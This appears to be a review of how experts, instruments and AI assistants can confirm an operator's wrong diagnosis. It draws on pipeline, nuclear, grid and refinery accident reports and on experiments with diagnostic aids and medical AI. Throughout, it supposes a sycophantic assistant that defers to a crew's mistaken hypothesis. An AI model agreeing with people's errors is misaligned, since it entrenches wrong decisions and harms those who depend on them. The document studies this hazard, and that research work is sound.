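Describing the alarm as "false" contributed a lot to the misdiagnosis. Under Enbridge's flowchart, analysts were supposed to report that the software was showing column separation and was "not reliable", and to leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. But the control room expected them to call the alarm "valid" or "false". At worst, an unreliable alarm is no evidence either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds of a leak. Calling it false lowers that estimate, although nobody has learned anything about the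 pipe.

The objection to the software also did not apply to the pressure transmitters at Marshall, which read zero, or to the meters, which showed a large loss of oil, because neither reading depended on the hydraulic model. The NTSB concluded that staff gave more weight to the analyst's flawed interpretation than to reliable signs such as the zero pressure.

The crew was probably right that there was column separation, but it was wrong about the cause. A large leak leaves a void in the pipe, which the software displays as column separation, so confirming the column separation would not have exposed the mistake. The crew needed to find out where the void had come from, and Enbridge already had a procedure for this. If pressure failed to spread along the line during a start-up, operators were to check the pressure held during the shutdown. If that pressure had been too low, the oil could have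 drained away and column separation was the likely explanation. If it had been sufficient, they were to treat the line as leaking. The NTSB lists sufficient holding pressure among the signs of a leak in the stored data.

Ordinary column separation was also unlikely at Marshall. The land there is fairly flat, and the three Line 6B alarms that staff had attributed to column separation in the previous year all concerned places much farther down the line. Yet the shift lead told the supervisor that it happened at Marshall quite often. An assistant with access to the alarm history could have quickly corrected that statement.

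An assistant that merely mentioned a leak would not have helped much. The night operator raised the possibility three hours before the second restart, and the shift lead, the supervisor and the terminal operator all did so later. The NTSB writes that the operator, shift lead and supervisor did not seek alternative explanations of the alarm, but the transcripts suggest that they named the alternative several times and never tested it. Each also seems to have assumed that someone else had examined the evidence. The analyst told investigators that checking pressures was the operator's job. The night operator, who was running three other pipelines, said he had expected the analyst and shift leads to look at the trends. A crew could easily make the same assumption about an assistant that has access to the plant data but has read only the question.

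The Marshall case only partly resembles an assistant deferring to an operator. On the first evening, the analyst proposed column separation and the operator accepted it, so the error began with the adviser, as it does in automation bias. The morning call is closer to false confirmation, because the crew was already acting on the diagnosis when a shift lead asked the expert to assess the main evidence against it, and the expert sided with the crew. There is no sign that the analyst wanted to please anyone.

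### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB described the analyst as the team's de facto leader. The analyst's role was to judge whether the software was working properly. Instead, the analyst supplied a cause for the alarm and recommended pumping harder, and the supervisor, who had the authority to refuse, deferred to that advice. The NTSB compared this with two earlier accidents in which the person in charge also relied on someone who seemed to know more. In Detroit in 1990, an airline captain who had just returned from a long absence let the first officer navigate on the ground, and the aircraft taxied onto an active runway and into the path of another. In Alaska in 2007, a ship's officer on a first watch left the navigation to a helmsman who had no mate's licence, and the ship ran onto rocks.

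The analyst had worked for 20 years as an operator and two as an analyst, but Enbridge regularly retested only its operators, not the analysts, shift leads or supervisors who advised and directed them. It mostly trained operators one at a time, with instructors playing the other roles, and held leak exercises once a year on simulators that did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms. Canada's National Energy Board, which also regulated Enbridge, likewise found that the company had repeatedly misread alarms and had not followed approved procedures.

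The NTSB asked the US pipeline regulator to require team training for control-centre staff and to extend its qualification rules to everyone involved in operating decisions. The NTSB also asked Enbridge to train its staff as teams twice a year, using the leak-detection software, and to make leak detection work during shutdowns, start-ups and column separation.

Enbridge had already introduced a procedure for documenting what staff tell each other at shift changes, given on-call managers a list of questions to ask, and stopped supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It had also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, without explaining it. That would prevent an analyst from giving the crew a persuasive explanation. But the most harmful answer at Marshall was the single word "false", and under the new rule an analyst could still report that an alarm was not valid.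 Requiring analysts to state which readings supported their verdict would have been more likely to reveal that the pressure record had not been checked.

Controllers at another company behaved similarly during a 2021 oil leak off Huntington Beach, California, the subject of the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release*. They shut down and restarted the pipeline seven times in 13 hours while they investigated leak alarms. Courthouse News reported that staff at first assumed the alarms were false. Investigators quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for California Shipping Fix After 2021 Oil Spill* counted eight alarms before controllers shut down and isolated the line. Company procedures called for this response at the first alarm, and following them would have made the spill much smaller.

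### A reactor, a power grid and a refinery

Three well-known accidents in other industries show the same persistence, but with instruments in the role that the analysts played at Marshall.

| Accident | Working hypothesis | Contrary evidence | What seemed to confirm it | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, 2010 | A vapour gap left by the shutdown | Zero pressure, most of the oil missing | Analysts, and no calls from the public | An outside caller |
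| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The reactor has plenty of water | Falling pressure, a hot discharge pipe | A full pressuriser, a valve light | A supervisor from the next shift |
| North American blackout, 2003 | The local grid is normal | Calls from neighbours | A failed alarm system | Further calls, too late |
| Texas City, 2005 | The tower holds a normal amount of liquid | Hours of liquid in and none out | A level gauge outside its range | Overflow and explosion |

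At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misjudged how much water was cooling the reactor (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, *The Need for Change*, 1979). On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and cooling water escaped. Pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank.

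The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser. Their training had stressed the danger of letting that tank fill completely. When it filled, they took this to mean that the reactor was full too and cut back the emergency pumps, which were supplying water the reactor needed.

Neither the falling pressure nor the high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve fit this explanation. But the valve or one near it had already been leaking slightly before the accident, and operators attributed the heat to that. A light on the control panel also misled them. It went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, even if the valve stayed open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. After more than two hours, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve, and the crew closed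 a backup valve behind it. That stopped the leak, but the reactor core was already badly short of water, and restoring stable cooling took many more hours.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the blackout's origin to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators received no message about the failure and continued to treat the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

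A neighbouring utility rang at 2:32 to ask about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and discounted the report. Between 3:05 and 3:42 three major lines failed after touching trees, and more calls came in from other control rooms and from a power station. Computer staff had restarted a failed server in the meantime but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, which should have offered an independent view, had trouble with its own monitoring software that afternoon. At about 3:42 a FirstEnergy operator realised that the computers were not updating. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06, which nobody did, could have prevented the wider collapse.

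The people who called FirstEnergy had independent instruments, and they were right. The operators compared each call with their own screens, found that the two conflicted, and trusted the screens. A crew could likewise reject an assistant's correct objection if the assistant cannot show why its data are better.

The chemical-industry case is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's 2007 report describes how operators restarting a unit fed liquid into a tall distillation tower for more than three hours without removing any. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. Shortly before the explosion it showed about 8 feet and falling, when the liquid was at about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound. When the pressure rose, operators attributed the rise to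 overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier start-ups, and vented some of the pressure. Comparing the liquid going in with the liquid coming out would have revealed the error, as it would have at Marshall, but nobody did this before the tower overflowed.

The valve light, the dead alarm system and the level gauge were as uninformative as an assistant that always defers. The crews could not have discovered this by checking the same instrument again. They needed an independent measurement, such as the temperature of a pipe, a reading from a neighbour's meter or the total amount of liquid pumped in.

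### Limits of accident reports

None of these control rooms had a conversational AI assistant. The accidents show that experts and instruments can help a wrong diagnosis survive, but they can't be used to estimate how often a language model would do the same. Investigators would also need records to recognise such a case. After the Marshall accident, they could establish that the word "false" was used because Enbridge recorded its control-centre calls. If an assistant confirmed an operator's mistake and the plant kept no log of the conversation, the accident report might list only the operator's error.

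Hindsight is another difficulty. After the Marshall accident, Enbridge specialists replayed a leak and a column separation on a simulator and concluded that the crew had had enough information to recognise the leak. But the NTSB pointed out that the specialists had chosen the locations in advance. They knew which readings mattered, while the night operator had several screens, four pipelines and a plausible reason for low pressure. Replaying an accident can still be a useful test if the people or assistants being tested do not know the answer.

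Even a careful record can leave it unclear who said what, which matters in a study of who deferred to whom. The NTSB's two documents on Marshall, published three months apart, differ on who remarked that the situation looked like a leak. The earlier one attributes the remark to the terminal operator and the later one to the night operator.

Accident reports also overrepresent failures. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the rising pressuriser level misled the operators too. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was not damaged. The event is much less famous than Three Mile Island because the operators corrected their mistake in time. A collection of disasters will contain few mistaken diagnoses that were corrected in time, and hardly any cases in which the first explanation was right.

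Those cases must have been common at Enbridge. In 2010 analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year across the whole pipeline system. The night analyst estimated that column separation explained three calls in five, which would be between 700 and 1,800 a year. The analysts made these diagnoses themselves, so some may have been wrong without anyone noticing. But most of these calls cannot have been about large leaks, because large leaks are eventually discovered. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* quotes Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, as saying that 99 leak alarms in 100 are false. That is a rule of thumb, but if it were accurate, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time. Further evidence would have to be 99 times as likely under a leak as under a harmless cause to make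 a leak as likely as not.

The NTSB's 2005 study of pipeline control systems covered 13 accidents, and in 10 of them controllers were slow to recognise the leak. Late diagnosis is therefore common in pipeline accidents serious enough to investigate, but we can't estimate from the study how often controllers misdiagnose alarms, because it left out the far larger number of alarms that led to no accident. Estimating that rate, or the share of errors a second opinion would catch, requires a setting where someone knows the right answer every time, including when the operator is correct.

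## Process-control experiments: crews and diagnostic aids

Researchers who stage a fault in a simulator know what is wrong, so they can measure what share of crews find it. Nuclear plants train their operators on simulators, and psychologists have built smaller simulated plants that students can learn to run in a day or two. Experiments on the nuclear simulators show how trained crews correct a wrong diagnosis, or fail to, without a machine's advice, while experiments on the smaller plants show what people do when a diagnostic aid is wrong. The aid in the smaller plants gave its diagnosis before the person had formed one, so those experiments measure automation bias and provide only indirect evidence about false confirmation.

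### Nuclear crews and hidden leaks

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews at two nuclear plants during their regular retraining. Up to 11 crews at each plant, most with four or five members, went through two simulated emergencies, which gave 38 cases. The researchers chose emergencies that the plants' written procedures did not fully cover. In each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, struggled to find the source of the problem and act on it. That share depends heavily on the scenario and on what counts as difficulty. In one scenario, three crews in eight never identified a leak.

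In the first scenario, water from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit leaked into a low-pressure system that normally cools the reactor after a shutdown. A relief valve sent the water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst and set off radiation alarms. The same leak then caused a pipe to break in a neighbouring building, which set off radiation alarms there too.

An early alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system pointed to the source, but it arrived among many others. Five of the 11 crews noticed it and checked that system's readings, and four of them identified the problem early. The other six crews missed the alarm or lost track of it. In one of these crews, someone called out the alarm, but at the debriefing the whole crew said they had been unaware of it. Four of the six recognised the problem only when an instructor, playing a colleague elsewhere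 in the plant, phoned with a strong clue. In a real plant that would have been too late to isolate the leak, because the pipe had already burst.

By the end, eight crews had an explanation that covered all the symptoms, but two still believed there were two separate leaks. A crew can explain whatever evidence doesn't fit the first fault by assuming a second, much as a bigger vapour pocket served as the explanation in the pipeline example.

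In another scenario, the crews had to decide whether a symptom came from a fault or from their own actions. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, had lost their water supply, and a relief valve on the pressuriser was leaking. The crews' efforts to restore the water supply cooled the plant. Cooling lowers both the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser, so a crew could attribute falling pressure to its own actions. A leak at the top of the pressuriser also lowers the pressure but can raise the water level, a combination that had misled operators at Three Mile Island.

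At one plant, five of eight crews worked out that there was a leak. One crew saw the level rising as the pressure fell and closed a valve behind the leaking one before the tank that was catching the water burst. Another crew saw the pressuriser fill up, the pressure drop and the tank burst, but never connected these events. A third blamed the rising level on a drain line that was out of service. Roth and colleagues point out that the drain line might explain the level but not the bubble forming in the reactor.

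An operator's own action is a persuasive explanation because the operator knows it happened. At Marshall, too, the pressure fell just as the operator was stopping the pumps. An assistant could help by calculating how far the crew's actions should have moved each reading, since any remaining change needs another cause. It would have to do this unprompted, because a crew satisfied with its explanation has no reason to ask.

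### Who corrects a wrong diagnosis

Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a person or team out of a fixation. They attribute this finding to 1987 research by Woods and others, but give no figures. In their account, the first diagnosis is normally reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Some problems make fixation more likely because early signs point strongly to a wrong answer and later signs point only weakly to the right one.

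The nuclear crews provide only weak evidence about who corrects a mistaken diagnosis. In the first scenario, five crews started with an implausible explanation, and three of them replaced it with a better one. Roth and colleagues report that in all three, a different crew member proposed the better explanation. But this would have happened about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) even if each person in a crew of five had been equally likely to think of it.

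The published transcript of one of these crews also complicates the count. An operator thought water was escaping through the seals of the main pumps. He said that closing a valve would show within seconds whether he was right, and the crew closed it. The pressure kept falling, so the seals were not the cause. The supervising operator then asked why they had ruled out the low-pressure system, and the technical adviser found the missed alarm in the printout. According to the transcript, the operator who had blamed the seals then suggested the better explanation himself. He had needed a failed test, a question and an overlooked piece of data, and an assistant could provide all three without naming a diagnosis.

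A crew can fail to correct one member's mistake. At the second plant, a supervising operator learned that part of the low-pressure system was out of service and apparently took this to mean that valves had already sealed it off. Nobody corrected him, and the crew never tried to isolate the leaking component, although the procedure they had open included that step.

Woods and Cook suggest seeking a view unbiased by the immediate context, or assigning someone to criticise the team's assessment. An assistant could provide the unbiased view by making an independent diagnosis. But once the operator has told it the working hypothesis, it is in much the same position as a colleague who has been in the room all along.

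The Cognitive Environment Simulation, an AI program built decades ago, modelled how crews reason about nuclear emergencies. In an earlier study that Roth and colleagues describe, it ran through two versions of a leak into the low-pressure system separately from the human crews, so it had no operator's opinion to adopt. It used the same evidence as the crews and followed the same line of reasoning, but it detected disturbances sooner and traced their implications more thoroughly. The comparison was small and the human crews were training instructors, so it is weak evidence of how large the program's advantage over working operators would be.

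### Symptom-based procedures and the technical adviser

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants changed their emergency procedures so that a crew could start responding without a diagnosis. Older procedures were written for specific accidents, so a crew that misdiagnosed the accident would follow the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from readings, such as falling pressure, and tell the crew how to keep the reactor cooled and contained whatever the cause. The NRC also required plants to have a shift technical adviser, a person with engineering training who helps the crew assess an emergency.

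All the crews that Roth and colleagues studied used detailed emergency procedures, so the study cannot show how many more would have failed without them. It does show that crews using the procedures still had to do some of the diagnosis themselves. One step required crews to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", to detect a broken steam line. Crews learned in training to answer yes even when pressure was falling, if they were causing the fall by cooling the plant. They therefore had to decide what was causing the fall before they could answer a question about a symptom. Across the two scenarios with a leak into the low-pressure system, 12 crews reached this step with falling pressure, and nine of them treated it as stable. Attributing the fall to their own cooling was correct in the first scenario, where no steam line had broken, but crews that used the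 same reasoning to explain away the leaking relief valve were wrong.

The procedures sometimes held crews back. When the relief valve was leaking, a note let crews decide whether to start emergency water injection if conditions got worse. At the debriefing, six of the eight crews at one plant said they had believed they could not act until the plant met an explicit criterion. An accurate understanding of the plant helped crews catch mistakes in following the procedures. Three crews missed an instruction to switch to another procedure, but all three noticed within two steps because the next action did not suit the plant's condition as they understood it.

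The evidence on advisers is anecdotal. In one case the procedures required a crew to switch off some pumps, switch them on again when the pressure fell, and switch them off again when it rose. The technical adviser saw that this loop could go on indefinitely and proposed leaving the pumps off so that the crew could move on to cooling the plant. The crew agreed, but an expert on the procedures later suggested that it would have been better to ignore the instruction to switch the pumps off and keep them running.

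Advisers were not the main source of ideas, at least in the first scenario. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing a valve that might have stopped the leak. An operator at the controls suggested it in six of those crews, and an adviser was among those who suggested it in only one. An adviser who has been listening to the crew may also have accepted its explanation, as the leak-detection analysts at Marshall seem to have done by the second morning.

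Andersen (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, notes that little is known about whether procedures and checklists reduce or amplify biases in a control-room emergency. A procedure that makes everyone check the pressure record will expose some wrong diagnoses. But if a procedure lets the crew choose a branch based on their own explanation, as the slack-line procedure at Marshall did, a wrong diagnosis can go unchallenged.

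### A diagnostic aid that is wrong once

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested what happens when a machine supplies the diagnosis. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a life-support system that controls the air in a spacecraft. Nine faults can occur in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including leaking valves, blocked valves and broken sensors. When an alarm comes on, the operator must identify the fault and order the right repair. The tank levels, flow rates and trends are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The software can therefore record which readings the operator opened before deciding.

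The 56 participants, all engineering students, learned to diagnose the faults by themselves in a session of four and a half hours, and all passed a test afterwards. The researchers then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the participant approved the diagnosis. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

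The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of 40 minutes, and then a wrong one.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Aid names the fault | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Aid also lists actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Aid also carries out actions | 5 of 14 (36%) |

In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aided participants had the same training and could open the same readings, so the aid's answer probably caused most of their errors. The three aided groups did not differ significantly from one another, which is unsurprising because one person changes a group's result by 7 percentage points. Limiting an assistant to diagnosis and leaving the choice of action to the operator may therefore not prevent commission errors.

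The aid still improved overall accuracy. While it was right, the aided groups diagnosed close to 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Counting the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, aided participants were right about 98% of the time, even though the aid led 18 of 42 people into an error that most of them would otherwise have avoided.

### Readings opened but not taken in

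Participants kept checking the aid while it was reliable, opening on average 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. They were a little less thorough with the most complicated faults, for which they also had to operate a control and watch the effect. Most participants whose aid carried out the actions tended to skip that step.

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Click timings showed that participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it moved through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that those who missed the error had looked at the numbers without taking them in. They thought confirmation bias was an unlikely explanation, because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted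 the aid.

Timing alone cannot settle this, because a person might also read a number quickly and misinterpret it. So in a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked the participant what they had seen. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, participants first had to pass a 45-minute practical test of unaided diagnosis.

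This time 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he followed it. By contrast, only four of the 77 people who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

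Three of the four who misremembered said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis predicted, when it had been much lower. Their expectations may have influenced what they saw or remembered, which would be closer to confirmation bias than Manzey and colleagues allow. But anyone who had not been paying attention would also guess the standard level, so these three answers don't show which explanation is right.

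A control-room log showing that the operator opened the right trend does not prove that the operator checked the assistant's answer. Asking the operator to state the reading, and what it should be if the diagnosis is correct, would be a better test, though it would not catch every kind of error. The crew at Marshall knew that the pressure was zero and had an explanation for it. AutoCAMS leaves little room for that kind of mistake, because each fault has known symptoms and the readings plainly contradict a wrong diagnosis. It is better suited to studying lapses of attention than how people reinterpret ambiguous evidence.

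### Training with failures

The second experiment also tested whether people check more carefully after seeing the aid fail. For half of the participants, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, and either five or 20 correct diagnoses followed before the final wrong one. The other half received the same number of correct diagnoses but no early failure.

Nine of the 44 people who had seen no earlier failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one (5%). The difference is statistically significant but rests on only 11 errors. The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier failure and the final one made no significant difference.

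The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. In the groups that worked for two hours, participants' ratings of the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as it gave correct answers. Yet these participants opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92.0% among those who had seen no failure. An operator who reports trusting an assistant again may therefore still be checking it. The experiment cannot show whether the habit would last through the months that might pass between failures of a good assistant.

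The kind of failure matters too. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied missed alarms, in which the aid fails to report a fault. They warned 23 engineering students that the aid might fail. During training, about half experienced two missed alarms, while the rest saw the aid work perfectly. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

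Experiencing missed alarms helped people notice the next one. At the first missed alarm in the test, 80% of those who had only received the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with such failures. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warning-only group had learned from the first. But 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups.

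By then, everyone had encountered at least two missed alarms, so the final diagnosis did not cleanly compare people with and without that experience. The first nine faults provide a better comparison because the aid had not yet failed in the test. Both groups checked its diagnoses equally poorly during those faults, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. By contrast, in an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the plant more closely when the aid reported no fault.

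The proportion of people misled varies widely across these experiments, even though the same research group ran them all on versions of the same simulation.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Earlier failures of the aid in the session | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | None | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | None | 20% |
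| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | One wrong diagnosis | 5% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | Two or more missed alarms | 74% |

The experiments differed in training, aid design and other details, so the table cannot isolate the effect of failures. It does suggest that no single figure from AutoCAMS would be a sound estimate of how often operators will follow a mistaken assistant.

Medical research gives less reason for optimism about training. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* says that attempts to reduce automation bias, including exposure to failures, have had little success so far. Even if such training works in control rooms, its effects seem specific to the failure that people have practised. Crews that have seen an assistant miss a leak, or name the wrong fault unprompted, may not learn to doubt it when it agrees with them. To learn that, they would probably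 need exercises in which they reach a wrong diagnosis, the assistant endorses it and the instructor then reveals the error. No participants in the AutoCAMS experiments had that experience.

### When the operator is wrong first

Professional operators have far more practice than students who learned a simulated plant in a day or two, but experience does not seem to remove automation bias. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft even though the aircraft's handling contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, although less often than novices.

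Other differences are harder to adjust for. AutoCAMS participants worked alone, so no colleague could question the aid's diagnosis, whereas crew members in the nuclear simulators sometimes questioned each other's. Unlike a conversational assistant, the aid could not explain its diagnosis or respond to objections, and those abilities might either expose a weak diagnosis or make it more persuasive. The final wrong diagnosis also came within a few hours of a warning that the aid might fail, so participants probably remembered the warning more clearly than an operator would after a year of correct answers.

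The biggest difference is that participants in AutoCAMS began with no hypothesis, whereas an operator who receives a false confirmation is already wrong. AutoCAMS participants nearly always found the fault when working without an aid, so a commission error usually meant that the aid had caused a mistake they would not otherwise have made. A false confirmation does harm only if the operator would otherwise have discovered the mistake, alone or with someone's help.

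Suppose 100 operators hold a wrong hypothesis and 30 of them would correct it in time without an assistant. If only 10 do so when the assistant agrees with them, its agreement has caused 20 lasting errors. The other 70 would have stayed wrong anyway, although an assistant that disagreed might have helped some of them. AutoCAMS provides neither number, because no participant started with a wrong diagnosis and then heard the aid agree.

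If Woods and Cook are right that people seldom escape a fixation by themselves, an assistant's agreement would rarely prevent operators from correcting a mistake alone. It could do more damage by replacing a fresh view that might have corrected them. A crew that would once have phoned a colleague may ask the assistant instead, and stop looking for other opinions when it agrees.

It is also unclear whether operators would check more or less carefully after an assistant confirms their diagnosis than the students did after the aid gave them one unprompted. An operator with a hypothesis has normally looked at some readings already, and may have noticed one that doesn't fit. But the students who caught the aid's error slowed down when a reading conflicted with what it had told them. An operator who expects the next reading to fit, both because of their own diagnosis and because the assistant agreed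 with it, may be even less likely than the students to slow down when it doesn't.

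## Experiments in which a machine agrees with a person's earlier judgement

In several experiments, mostly in medicine, researchers recorded a person's judgement before the person saw a machine's answer. This let them pick out the cases in which both were wrong and see what the person did next, which was not possible in the AutoCAMS experiments. In most of the medical experiments, the machine was image-analysis software that was not given the doctor's diagnosis, so it confirmed a wrong diagnosis only when it happened to make the same mistake. These experiments are therefore evidence of how people react to false confirmation, but not of how often a sycophantic assistant would produce it.

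### Dermatologists and the AI making the same mistake

The most detailed counts come from 109 clinicians who judged from images whether skin lesions were melanomas, a dangerous cancer, or harmless moles. They first diagnosed the lesions alone, then diagnosed them again with an AI's help in later sessions, at least two weeks apart. Wies and colleagues reported the results when the AI gave both a diagnosis and an explanation.

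| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Clinician changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) |

The clinicians changed 8% of their diagnoses when the AI agreed with them and 52% when it disagreed. Whether the original diagnosis was correct made much less difference. When the AI agreed, they changed wrong diagnoses somewhat more often than correct ones, so a few clinicians may have noticed the mistake. But they also changed 58 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with, which suggests that people change some answers on a second look regardless of the AI's answer.

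Keeping a diagnosis after the AI agreed was usually the right decision. A clinician's first diagnosis had a 34% chance of being wrong, which fell to 15% when the AI agreed. There were only two possible answers, so changing the diagnosis would have meant choosing one that neither the clinician nor the AI supported. Clinicians in the experiment could not order a biopsy, but an operator whose AI agrees with them can usually check another instrument. The low rate of revision is more worrying if it means people would also skip such a check.

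The clinicians gave their first diagnoses without seeing the AI's answers, but their mistakes still overlapped with the AI's. The AI was wrong about 29% of the lesions that clinicians had misdiagnosed and 15% of those they had diagnosed correctly, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. If the errors had been unrelated, the AI would have confirmed about 100 wrong diagnoses instead of 150. If the clinicians had corrected these 150 errors as often as they corrected errors when the AI rightly disagreed, they would have corrected 83 instead of 19. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since errors that the AI shares are likely to be harder to recognise.

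Greater skill did little to help clinicians correct errors they shared with the AI. The 15 most accurate clinicians kept 12 of 13 such errors, and the 20 least accurate kept 37 of 41. Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), likewise found that no skill group reliably caught false confirmations across 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. The thesis is probably not an independent replication, because 109 clinicians making 45 decisions each would produce exactly 4,905.

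In an earlier experiment that also measured confidence, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*) showed 12 dermatologists 100 images each, twice. The second time, the dermatologists saw their own earlier answer next to the AI's. They kept 99% of the errors that the AI shared, and their average confidence in those answers rose from 62% to 70%. When the AI disagreed, their confidence fell by about 15 percentage points, whether they had been right or wrong.

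The AI also displayed its confidence, which averaged 36% for shared errors and 75% for shared correct answers. The dermatologists seem to have taken some notice, since their own confidence rose by 7.5 points for shared errors and 12.4 points for shared correct answers. But they hardly ever reconsidered an answer the AI agreed with, even when it displayed low confidence. The sample included only about 90 shared errors, and the participants had also co-authored the paper.

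False confirmation can account for a large share of the errors that remain when people use an AI. It made up 131 of the 413 remaining errors, or about a third, in the study of 109 clinicians. In an experiment in Rikard Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, 11 physicians made 330 diagnoses concerning recurrent ear infections in children, and false confirmation made up more than two-thirds of the remaining errors. These shares depend heavily on how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, so neither would be a good estimate for a control room.

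None of these results shows how many of the shared errors people would have corrected without the AI's advice. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that reviewed its answers unaided. Maron's dermatologists could see their earlier answers and might have kept nearly all of them anyway.

### Pathologists and advice close to their own estimate

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests only work with enough tumour DNA. The estimate is a number, so an AI can partly agree with it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimates came from a working model and included its real mistakes. In each round, half of the images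 had a ten-second countdown.

To measure confirmation bias, the researchers selected cases in which the expert's first estimate and the AI's erred in the same direction and the expert's final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. Experts ended up closer to the AI's estimate when it had been closer to their own first estimate. For every extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first one, the expert's final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

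This pattern can occur without bias. Suppose an expert always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate. If the expert starts at 40% and the AI's estimate is 50%, the final answer is 43.9%, which is 6.1 points from the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 60%, the final answer is 47.8%, which is 12.2 points away. The distance grows by 0.61 points for each extra point of disagreement, even though the expert treats all advice alike.

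Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight experts gave to the AI. The weight was 0.60 when the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's and 0.43 when it was further away. This difference is consistent with confirmation bias, but the evidence is weak. The weights have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference between the weights is smaller than its margin of uncertainty, and the researchers did not test it. They also filtered the two groups of cases differently. The experts were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), but the two groups contained different images, and the close cases may have been easier.

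The 0.61 figure was 0.65 without time pressure and 0.56 with it, although the researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so that automation bias displaces confirmation bias.

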